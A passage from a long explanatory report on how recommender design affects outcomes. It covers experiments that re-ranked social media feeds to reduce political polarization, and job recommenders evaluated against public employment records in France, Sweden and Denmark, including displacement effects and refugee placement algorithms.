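If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, an experiment that only switches a ranker off will miss the influence the ranker has already had. This may help explain the null results at Meta. The choice of outcome also matters. If X had measured only affective polarization, it would have found no effect, even though its algorithm was changing users' views on the war in Ukraine.

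### Why attitudes barely move

A large change to a feed can have little effect on a person's overall exposure to politics. About 30% of the timelines in the Twitter audit contained no political tweets, and Nyhan and colleagues report that political information and news were a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook. People also hear about politics from family, television and other websites, which the experiments did not change.

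The changes may also have offset each other. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content. If the reduction made users slightly less hostile and the increase made them slightly more hostile, average hostility could stay the same.

Attitudes towards the parties also build up over many years. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) puts the average rise in US affective polarization over recent decades at 0.6 degrees a year, on a scale that compares people's warmth towards the two parties. Even if engagement-based ranking had caused that whole rise, preventing three months of it would lower polarization by only 0.15 degrees. If the standard deviation were 20 degrees, the smallest effect the Meta experiments could reliably detect would be about 0.7 degrees, more than a year's rise. The null results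 are therefore good evidence against a large effect that disappears quickly once the feed changes, but weak evidence against one that builds up slowly.

A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that views on current policy can shift within weeks, while political identities take much longer. This fits the results on X but doesn't explain why the Meta experiments found no change in issue opinions either. A better explanation for the Meta results may be that participants kept following the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, and leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranker.

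These experiments also do not measure how writers would adapt if a whole platform changed its ranker, so the effect on attitudes could be larger or smaller than the measured effect.

None of these studies tested the best feed available for reducing hostility. A chronological feed is not designed to find civil posts or accurate reports about the other party. When Stray and colleagues tested rankers designed for that purpose, affective polarization fell slightly.

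## Field experiments that re-ranked feeds and measured political attitudes

Researchers outside the platforms can't change a feed at its source, but they can change it in the user's browser. A browser extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, passes their text to the researchers' server, and shows the user a rearranged list. The platform's ranker still does most of the selecting, so these experiments measure the effect of adding a second ranker designed to reduce hostility.

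### A week of fewer hostile posts on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives the details. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features. These "hostile" posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

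The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser. They saw their ordinary feeds for three days and then spent seven days in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so treated users saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

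Participants rated their feelings about the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), in short surveys inside the feed and again the day after the experiment ended. All the effects in this table are statistically significant.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after (degrees) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
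| 95% confidence interval | +0.15 to +4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed (degrees) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The emotional effects were no longer detectable the next day. The two next-day results for warmth towards the other party are each fragile, because their confidence intervals nearly reach zero. They are more convincing together, because they point in opposite directions, as the theory predicts.

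Hiding nine-tenths of the hostile posts changed warmth about as much as adding a quarter more. Additional hostile posts may matter more than missing ones, or experiments of this size may be unable to measure either effect precisely. In the final survey, 74% of participants said the extension had not noticeably affected their experience, which makes it unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond a day.

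### Five rankers for three platforms

For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, and lengthened the experiment from a week to several months. They held a competition for rankers that might improve relations between groups, and judges picked eight finalists from 21 entries. The experiment tested three of the entries and two other rankers that the organizers chose. Those two rely on Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the language of comments, and Jigsaw partly funded their tests.

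*Uprank Bridging* sorts posts and comments by the average of six Perspective scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts from the same average and subtracts two penalties:

score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of the six scores, P averages scores for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T averages scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a heartfelt but furious post has B = 0.5, P = 0.6 and T = 0.4, while a mild one has B = 0.3, P = 0.1 and T = 0.1. The first ranker puts the furious post on top, by 0.5 to 0.3, while the second puts the mild post on top, by 0.2 to 0. Both rankers only reorder the posts the platform has sent. On average they moved a post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

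The other three rankers bring in posts from outside the user's feed. *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political and social issues with similar ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4o-mini estimates, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average member of each party would find a post. A post needs at least 3 for each party, and its lower score determines its priority. A post with scores of 5 and 3 therefore has lower priority than one with 4 and 4.

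*Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts in which people express views that others wouldn't expect of them, such as a Democratic politician who rejects reparations for African Americans. It also uses the user's survey answers on nine political issues to look for posts that the user probably disagrees with from sources the user usually agrees with, and the reverse.

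*Add News* inserts posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable. It draws a quarter of these posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, then picks those closest in topic to the posts already in the user's feed. The inserted posts make up at most 15% of the posts a user sees in a day.

### How many people, and for how long

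More than 255,000 people started the screening survey, and about 17,100 installed the extension. The main sample consists of the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankers or to a control group about twice the size of each ranker's group. The server took half a second to return every feed, including the unchanged ones, so that speed would not differ between groups.

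The group sizes in the paper's table add up to 9,709, not 9,386. The supplement explains most of the gap. The larger number includes people who kept the extension for a week but did not complete the first survey. The supplement also gives this number as 9,701 in one place. The results on attitudes depend on fewer people, because only 53% of the main sample, about 5,000 people, completed a later survey. The assigned ranker had no detectable effect on who answered.

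The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but it did not measure anyone's attitudes after a full six months of treatment. The two Perspective rankers started on 6 September. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. Participants answered the second survey in the week before the November election, when some Facebook feeds had been different for only eight days. They answered the third in January, before the inauguration, when the longest-treated users had spent about four and a half months with a changed feed.

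The main estimates combine answers from both later surveys. Stray and colleagues suspect they measured a stable, long-run effect, because users typically adjust to a ranking change within about three months. That may be true of the January answers, but not of the pre-election ones.

### The pooled results

Stray and colleagues publicly preregistered ten primary outcomes, including social media use, before the rankers started. The table shows the average effects of the five rankers on the survey outcomes, with confidence intervals calculated from the supplement's standard errors. The experiences index combines two of the ten primary outcomes, and social trust was a secondary outcome.

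| Outcome | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Reported experiences on the platforms (higher is better) | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Empathy with the other side | +0.012 | −0.043 to +0.067 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to +0.034 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to +0.055 |
| Belief that the other side supports violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to +0.071 |
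| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to +0.066 |
| Social trust (secondary) | +0.062 | +0.005 to +0.119 |

The remaining survey outcome, negative emotions, came from questions inside the feed. Few people answered them, and the researchers found no effect.

The polarization index combines the difference in how warmly people feel towards each party (the thermometer gap) with the difference in how comfortable they are having friends from each. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing about two and a half years of the rise in US polarization. The change in the index is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the change in the thermometer gap alone isn't. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1.

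About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Warmth and comfort rose by 0.025 SD towards the other side and fell by 0.028 SD towards people's own side, though neither change alone is significant. A ranker rewarded on this index would therefore gain as much from making Democrats like Democrats less as from making them like Republicans more. A sponsor who wants goodwill between the parties would do better to reward warmth towards the other side, as Piccardi and colleagues measured it.

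The study tested enough outcomes that some could look significant by chance, which is another reason for caution. A strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005. The worsening of reported experiences (p ≈ 0.002) would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarization (p ≈ 0.02) would not. Still, the rankers probably did reduce polarization, though possibly by an amount close to zero, because most of them aimed to do so, all five estimates show a decrease, and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction.

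The evidence of no effect is stronger for some outcomes than for others. The data rule out an average change in well-being of more than about 0.04 SD in either direction, but news knowledge could have changed by up to 0.11 SD without the experiment detecting it. News knowledge fell by a statistically significant 0.147 SD among participants who were not Democrats, with no detectable change among Democrats. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this could be a chance finding. If it is real, a team that looked only at the average would miss that its ranker left non-Democrats less informed.

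### Differences between the rankers

In this table, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. The last three columns show the change in minutes of active use per day.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
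| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization, but it worsened people's reported experiences more than any other ranker did. The experience questions covered meaningful connections, useful information, upsetting incidents and content that people consider bad for the world. Add News was meant to increase news knowledge but did not detectably do so. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that the rankers may have needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side may be dispiriting.

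The paper adds that Add News and Challenging Stereotypes show people posts from accounts they don't follow, and that some of the posts they replace may have been valuable. This can't be the whole explanation, because Add News doesn't remove any posts, and Diverse Approval swaps posts in much the same way as Challenging Stereotypes without a detectable loss.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best compromise. It reduced polarization almost as much as Add News, with no detectable change in reported experiences, and it was the only ranker to raise social trust significantly. Its advantage over plain Uprank Bridging is small enough to be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that demoting outrage matters more than promoting compassion. The differences in polarization among all five rankers are also small enough to be due to chance.

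Diverse Approval is the purest attempt at promoting bridging content, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. This may be only weak evidence against bridging, because the developers did not systematically check GPT-4o-mini's guesses about what Republicans and Democrats would value, and they adjusted the ranker several times during the experiment. Among other changes, they added sources with a wider range of political leanings and, after the election, shortened the maximum age of inserted posts.

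### A purpose-built feed on Bluesky

Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, didn't have to work on top of a platform's ranker. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build complete feeds. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 US partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election:

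- a chronological feed
- a feed ranked by predicted engagement
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which gives less weight to extreme political users, limits toxic posts and very frequent posters, and promotes constructive dialogue

The study is a Registered Report, meaning the journal, *Nature*, reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. The researchers theorize that people learn from a feed what others consider normal. Someone whose feed is full of outrage may conclude that most people approve of it and become more hostile as a result.

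According to a summary of the results, the engagement feed contained 5.1% more posts that were moralizing, emotional or about conflict between groups than the chronological feed before the election, and 23.1% more after it. Its users were about 5 points less accurate at judging what other people consider acceptable. After the election, it raised perceived dislike of the other side by about 4.5 points and of people's own side by about 3.5, and its users enjoyed Bluesky less.

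The diversified feed contained 6% to 7% less of this content than the engagement feed. Its users judged norms more accurately and enjoyed Bluesky at least as much as before, but the feed did not significantly change animosity. Unexpectedly, people underestimated how tolerant their peers were of toxic political posts. A ranker rewarded for improving users' accuracy about norms could therefore lead them to see their peers as more tolerant of such posts than they had thought.

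A referee for the journal warned that Brady's original plan, for 1,600 participants, could detect only effects of about 0.10 SD or more, whereas a comparable study with more than 17,000 people had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 SD. The final experiment was larger, but according to the summary, the team designed it to detect effects of 0.20 SD, so it could easily have missed a fall in animosity as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

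Another referee objected to the plan to recruit people to open anonymous accounts on a network where they knew no one. This makes it easier to control what people see, but harder to generalize the results to a service they have used for years. A third pointed out that the feed then called "representative" was not designed to show a random sample of opinion, and that a truly representative feed might be the most polarizing.

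### The three experiments side by side

| Experiment | Platform and people | Duration of the changed feed | Compared with | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues, five rankers | Facebook, Reddit and X; 9,386 | Up to about 4½ months by the last survey | The platforms' own feeds | Polarization −0.027 SD; gap between parties −1.5 degrees | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X; worse experiences |
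| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | X; 727 | 7 days | X's own feed | Warmth towards the other party +2.1 degrees | No significant change in use |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | X; 529 | 7 days | X's own feed | Warmth towards the other party −2.5 degrees | No significant change in use |
| Brady and colleagues, engagement feed | Bluesky; 2,000 across three feeds | 8 weeks | Chronological feed | Perceived dislike of the other side about 4.5 points higher after the election | Less enjoyment after the election |
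| Brady and colleagues, diversified feed | Same experiment | 8 weeks | The other two feeds | No significant change in animosity | Enjoyment maintained or improved |

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree effect with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, and suggest that this kind of research may be producing replicable results. But the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 degrees also includes cooling towards one's own. If each contributed half of the 1.5 degrees, the change in warmth towards the other party would be about 0.75 degrees, roughly a third of the effect on X.

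One would expect a weaker treatment to have a smaller effect. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, told them to use X only in the browser, and removed nearly all hostile posts from view. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could spend most of their time on their phones, where their feeds were unchanged.

Both effects are small compared with those of one-off exercises, such as watching a video or talking to someone from the other party. Stray and colleagues cite a review that found an average effect of 5.4 degrees for attempts to reduce partisan animosity, most of them one-off. But the effects of one-off exercises tend to fade, while a platform can keep a ranker running for everyone with little extra effort.

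### Can polarization fall without a loss of engagement?

The subtitle of Stray and colleagues' paper promises less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". Whether that is true depends on the platform.

On X, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day, about 11% of the roughly three minutes the extension recorded per participant. Likes, replies and other interactions rose by about 20%. Stray says he doesn't know why. The result is evidence that X's ranker could have been getting more engagement, at least from these desktop users.

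On Facebook, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day, or 6.5%, and interactions fell by about 6%. Meta would not overlook a 6.5% loss, since Bakhshi and colleagues there thought a 0.03% gain in sessions worth reporting. On Reddit, time spent fell by 0.20 minutes a day, or 11%, without a detectable change in interactions. Across the three platforms, the estimated loss is 0.19 minutes a day, which is significant only at the 10% level.

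These figures probably don't describe all five rankers. The pooled results for X and Reddit match those for the two Perspective rankers alone to three decimal places, and the Facebook result differs by 0.001. The likely reason is that the statistical model compares people who enrolled on the same day and are equally far from the start of their treatment. The control group's start date follows that of the Perspective rankers, so most users of the three later rankers have no matching controls. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes on X, and losses of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

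Participants who used both Facebook and X may have moved some of their time from Facebook to X. Those who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment spent only 0.02 fewer minutes a day on Facebook. The extension changed all three feeds at once, so the experiment can't show what one platform would gain or lose by changing its ranker alone.

It also does not show which feed reduced polarization, because each participant has one set of attitudes but may use three platforms. Without the X users, the estimated fall is 0.015 SD and no longer significant. This is consistent with the change on X causing most of the reduction, but with so many fewer people, a real effect on the other platforms could also go undetected.

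The week-long experiment on X fits the same pattern but is weaker evidence about engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that any effect would be small. But the rates were 16% and 38% lower than in the control group, and the sample of 727 people was too small to rule out losses that a company would care about.

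The claim has some support on X but is doubtful on Facebook and Reddit, where users spent less time. On Bluesky, the diversified feed kept users happy but did not detectably reduce animosity. People's reported experiences worsened on average in the same months that they spent more time on X.

### Who and what the experiments leave out

The extension works only in a desktop browser, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues accepted only Chrome users who said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer. The extension also left posts without text in place, so the results are weak evidence about services built around video, such as TikTok. If a participant switched from a laptop to a phone, the measured time fell even if their total use did not.

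The participants were also volunteers who let researchers record and rearrange their feeds. Only 3.7% of the people who started the screening made it into the main sample. About 62% of that sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic, as were 66% of the participants in the experiment on X. Random assignment can't show how people who would never install the extension would respond, and those people may include many of the most hostile or distrustful users. All three experiments took place in the same country during the same presidential campaign.

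Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranker, because it would reach people's phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians might change what they write to suit the new ranking. The first two arguments are reasonable. The third change could increase or reduce the effect, because some writers would become more constructive and others would add an invented anecdote to the same attack.

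### Labels chosen in advance

None of these rankers learned from the attitudes the researchers measured, so thermometer answers never changed a score. People chose the content labels and their weights beforehand because they believed such content would reduce or increase hostility. In Uprank Bridging, six qualities, including compassion and curiosity, each get a weight of one-sixth because the developers chose to weight them equally, not because data showed they were equally useful. In the experiment on X, the researchers similarly decided to count posts with four of eight features as hostile.

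This makes the labels proxies, and some were poor ones. Stray and colleagues had also planned to reward "nuance" but dropped it after finding that the classifier mostly measured comment length. They noticed this by looking at the results, but a weaker link between a label and people's attitudes would be much harder to see.

In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three of the eight features predicted colder feelings towards the other party: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of politicized facts. A designer might improve the labels by giving these three more weight. But the researchers did not vary the features separately, so people who saw more of one may have differed in other ways.

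The simplest way to reward a ranker for the measured outcome would be to keep whichever version reduced polarization most, but this would be expensive. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, and its data can't reliably distinguish the best of its five rankers from the worst. Tuning a ranker would require comparing many more versions, since "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" alone has 15 adjustable weights.

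## Recommenders judged by employment records

Employers usually have to report new hires to the tax office or another public body. These records are independent of a job board's own logs, so researchers can use them to judge a recommender without surveying anyone. Public employment services in several countries have run such tests.

### Recommending by predicted hiring

France's public employment service, France Travail, keeps files on job seekers' skills, experience, desired occupation, lowest acceptable wage and longest acceptable commute. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that learns from these files which vacancies lead to hires. The data cover one region and include 516,776 vacancies and 75,744 hires. For each person who found a job, training pushes that job's score above the scores of vacancies that did not lead to a hire.

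Caseworkers record whether a person was hired, and the researchers added employers' official declarations of new hires where they could link them to a vacancy. They then checked how often the job a person took was among the recommender's top 10, 20, 50 or 100 for that week.

This check measures only prediction, because a recommender could pass it perfectly by listing jobs that people would have found anyway. Measuring how much a recommender benefits people takes a randomized trial.

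### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

France Travail also matches vacancies to what job seekers say they want, giving most weight to occupation and skills. Bied and colleagues built a similar ranking and found that it had little in common with the ranking by predicted hiring. On average, the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th on stated criteria, and the vacancy that best fitted the criteria ranked 4,403rd on hiring score. An application to a typical vacancy from the criteria-based list had about a 2% chance of success, compared with 6% for the hiring-based list.

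To combine the two, Bied and colleagues model the decision to apply. Applications take effort and rejection hurts, so a job with a low chance of success has to be more attractive to be worth trying. If a is the probability that the person applies and p is the probability that an application succeeds, the value of showing the vacancy is proportional to:

value = p × −ln(1 − a)

The formula assumes a particular statistical distribution (the logistic) for differences in taste. As a rises, value rises faster than the chance of a hire, because a job that many people would apply for also tends to give the successful applicant a larger gain. Three invented vacancies show how the rankings can differ:

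| Vacancy | Would apply (a) | Hired if they apply (p) | Chance of a hire (a × p) | Value (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 18.3 |
| Good job | 40% | 5% | 2.0% | 25.5 |
| Safe job | 20% | 6.5% | 1.3% | 14.5 |

A ranker that predicts applications puts the dream job first, and one that predicts success after applying puts the safe job first. The good job has the highest value. Ranking by the overall chance of a hire also puts the good job first but reverses the order of the dream and safe jobs. When few people apply, the last two columns give nearly the same order. In the real experiments, fewer than 1% of recommendations led to an application, so ranking by the predicted chance of a hire alone would lose little.

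Bied and colleagues emailed lists of ten vacancies to job seekers and randomly varied the algorithm behind each list. In 2022, with 18,947 participants, the algorithm behind the best-rated list kept the half of the vacancies with the highest hiring scores and sorted them by stated criteria. That list got about 15% more clicks per vacancy than the criteria-based list. In 2023, with 30,973 participants, lists from two new algorithms had roughly twice the application rate of the criteria-based list. One algorithm predicted applications, and the other predicted hires from stated criteria and predicted applications.

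The experiments provide much less evidence about employment. The first produced three observed hires. In the second, the criteria-based list led to about one hire per 2,400 recommendations. One mixed list led to about three times as many hires per recommendation, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Everyone in both experiments received recommendations, so neither experiment can show whether any of the lists helped people find work. Bied and colleagues also estimate that their best algorithms come close to the ideal ranking, but their model assumes that job seekers know their chances and don't compete with each other.

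### Trials that followed people into work

Sweden's largest job board, Platsbanken, belongs to the public employment service and lists almost every vacancy in the country. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) added personal recommendations to it from April 2021 to March 2022. An ordinary algorithm recommended vacancies viewed by people with similar click histories. Under data-protection law, as the service interpreted it, researchers could use employment records to evaluate the recommender, but the service could not use them to run it, so the records never entered the recommendation scores.

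The trial included 1.9 million users, a random half of whom saw recommendations. The researchers could link about 245,000 of the users to employment records because those people had registered as unemployed at some point since 2019.

Users clicked 44% more on the vacancies recommended to them, but partly in place of other vacancies, so total clicks rose by only 0.4%. Total applications did not change detectably. Among the linked users, 60.5% of the control group had some earnings in the months after the trial reached them, and the recommendations raised this by 0.4 percentage points. That is a relative increase of 0.7%, or four more people with work per thousand. A later version of the paper, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, puts the increase at 0.6%.

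The effect is barely statistically significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a change this small would require about 234,000 people in each group, by the formula given earlier, which is nearly twice as many as the trial could link to records. A platform tuning its weights on employment would find it very hard to tell two decent versions apart.

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, by Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, reports a French trial that recommended employers instead of vacancies. The trial randomized about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. The algorithm predicted which establishments were likely to recruit and distributed job seekers among them to maximize total potential employment. Job finding rose by 1%, for short-term contracts. Applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as effective as applications to the average firm,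 so the small overall effect does not mean the firms were badly chosen.

Results from other trials are mixed. Belot, Kircher and Muller, in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, suggested alternative occupations to long-term unemployed people in the UK. The suggestions had positive effects on finding a stable job, which were significant among those who searched at least once. In a trial with just over 1,250 participants, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) found that recommendations based on past experience or on skills tended to improve job finding. But encouraging job seekers to use a site with search tips and recommendations had no effect on employment in a French experiment with 212,277 people, described in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* by Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues.

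### Ten applicants for one vacancy

All these comparisons can mislead if a person who gets a job takes one that someone else would otherwise have got. Suppose a service randomly picks ten of twenty unemployed drivers and recommends the same vacancy to all ten. They all apply and one gets the job. The hiring rate is then 10% in the advised group and 0% in the other, but the benefit depends on what would have happened to the vacancy without the advice.

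| Without the advice, the vacancy would have | Hired in the trial: advised | Hired in the trial: not advised | Extra hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| gone to one of the other ten drivers | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| stayed empty | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 |

In both cases, the employment records are accurate and the measured gain is the same 10 points. In the first case, though, the recommender has only changed who got the job, an effect called displacement.

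The example also shows that advice can become less effective when many people receive the same advice. Suppose each driver would have a 30% chance of being hired if no other advised driver applied. Sending ten drivers to ten different vacancies would then produce three hires on average, while sending all ten to the same vacancy could produce at most one. A ranker that scores each person separately would not account for this difference.

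Researchers can measure such effects by giving the advice to a larger share of people in some places than in others. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, did this in Denmark with all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment insurance benefits on 17 March 2019. In ten municipalities nobody got the advice, in 44 a random 60% did, and in the other 44 a random 90% did. The advice appeared on a page that benefit recipients had to visit every week.

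One group saw up to three alternative occupations, taken from the moves that unemployed Danes made most often in 2013–2016. A second group saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, and a third saw both. The table shows the effect on earnings over the following year, compared with people in similar areas who got no advice.

| Share of job seekers in the area who got advice | Alternative occupations | Number of vacancies | Both |
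|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +8.7% | +8.5% | +7.8% |
| 50% to 75% | none detected | +2.1% | none detected |
| Over 75% | none detected | none detected | none detected |

Altmann and colleagues trace the decline to competition among the people who got advice. Where few people got advice, those who did applied to occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than the control group chose. This advantage disappeared as the share of people getting advice rose, because people with similar profiles got similar suggestions. The control group was not harmed, and may have gained slightly as others applied elsewhere. In this trial, displacement mainly hurt other users of the recommender.

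The pattern is more convincing than the size of the gains. The suggestions raised the share of applications going to recommended occupations by only 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5%, a small change to produce 8.7% more earnings. The measure of local exposure also counts neighbouring municipalities. Since every municipality that gave any advice gave it to at least about 60% of its job seekers, almost everyone advised in a low-exposure area must have lived next to one of the ten municipalities that gave none. The largest gains therefore come from a limited set of places. As a check, Altmann and colleagues looked at people who had been unemployed a year earlier and found no significant relation between their earnings and their area's later exposure.

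The Swedish researchers also tested for displacement by randomly barring half of the vacancies from ever being recommended, so each user had some matches that appeared on the site and some that stayed hidden. Showing a match made the user 10% more likely to work for that employer (5% in the later version), but much of this came from people choosing one employer instead of another. Counting shown and hidden matches together, the recommendations raised employment at these workplaces by 2%. The extra applications alone would have raised it by 3.1%, but they succeeded less often, which reduced the gain by about 1 percentage point. Increased competition reduced it by only about 0.05 points.

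From November 2021, they also withheld recommendations from half of the local job markets outside Stockholm. Vacancies that nobody saw as recommendations did not get detectably fewer clicks in markets with recommendations than in markets without them. All this suggests that displacement was limited. But firms with more recommended vacancies did not hire detectably more people. Each recommended vacancy got only about 2% more applications, so the test could easily have missed a small increase in hiring.

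The project's report to the European Commission, *Direct Empirical Evidence on Labor Market Search Theories* (on CORDIS), attributes around 500 extra matches in a year to the recommender. A rise of 0.4 percentage points among the roughly 122,500 linked users who saw recommendations gives about 490 matches. This calculation counts every additional job in the treated group as an additional job for the country, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate unless displacement was zero.

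Differences in design may explain why Denmark had more displacement than Sweden. The Swedish system gave each user an individual list and left out vacancies that had received more than 200 clicks in the previous month. The Danish system sent everyone with the same profile towards the same few occupations. In France, Behaghel and colleagues accounted for displacement by maximizing employment for all job seekers together. An earlier version of their study, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* (2022), estimates that moving some people out of crowded job markets helped those who stayed, and that added competition in the destination markets offset only part of this gain.

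Another remedy is to give advice only to those who benefit most. In low-exposure areas of Denmark, suggesting other occupations added about four times as many working hours for people whose own occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for people with better prospects. Advising only the first group would also limit the number of competing users, but it would withhold a nearly free service from everyone else.

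### Placing refugees

An algorithm can also choose where someone looks for work. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues used records of refugees in the United States and Switzerland to predict each person's chance of employment in every possible location. The algorithm then assigned people to locations to maximize predicted employment within each location's capacity.

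On this estimate, employment would have risen from about 34% to 48% shortly after arrival in the United States, and from about 15% to 26% in the third year in Switzerland. These relative gains of roughly 40% and 70% are many times larger than those in the job-board trials, partly because a placement determines a person's whole local job market, while a recommendation is easy to ignore.

But these gains are simulated. The model predicted how refugees who had already settled would have done in places where most of them had never lived. Those predictions could be wrong if officials had placed people for reasons missing from the records, such as a relative who could arrange a job. Assigning many people with the same skills to one town could also create the competition seen in Denmark.

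Switzerland announced a pilot of the algorithm with new arrivals in 2018. Comparing the later employment of people placed by the algorithm with that of people placed in the usual way would measure its effect directly. The 2018 percentages are forecasts made before any such comparison, not trial results.

### What makes a hire verifiable

Employment records are useful mainly because the recommender's owner doesn't write them. A job board can't add a salary to the tax register the way it can raise its click counts by changing a button. Evaluators still need a control group to exclude jobs that people would have found anyway.

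Employment records also cover people who stop using the service or would not answer a survey. A Danish job seeker who never logged in again still appeared in the earnings data. Following each person costs little, so a trial can include all of a country's unemployed people, run for a year, and measure later employment directly instead of relying on a surrogate.

Records can also link a recommendation to a hire, though incompletely. The job board records which vacancy it showed to whom, the application log shows who responded, and the register shows who later paid that person. Swedish records identify the employer but not the vacancy, so someone who applied for one job at a hospital and got another there counts as a match. French records can miss hires made outside the employment service. No register records whether a person likes the job, so Bied and colleagues had to infer that part of the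 outcome from applications.

A social feed has only the first link in this chain, the log of what it showed. No public office records how warmly people feel towards the opposing political party, and no single post corresponds to a change in that feeling the way a vacancy corresponds to a job. The outside records that do exist cover narrow acts. American voter files, for example, show whether someone voted, so a platform could use them to check whether it had raised turnout, but not whether it had made voters less hostile.

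## What happened when companies changed what their rankers reward

Job boards can be checked against tax records, but most of what is known about changes to social feeds comes from the companies that made the changes. Company statements record what a company said it wanted but are poor evidence of results, because the company chooses which figures to publish. Leaked internal documents tend to be franker because employees wrote them for colleagues, but each may give only one team's view, and leakers and journalists chose which ones the public would see. Former employees can explain why a company acted as it did, though some now campaign for changes at the same companies.

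### YouTube: clicks, watch time and satisfaction

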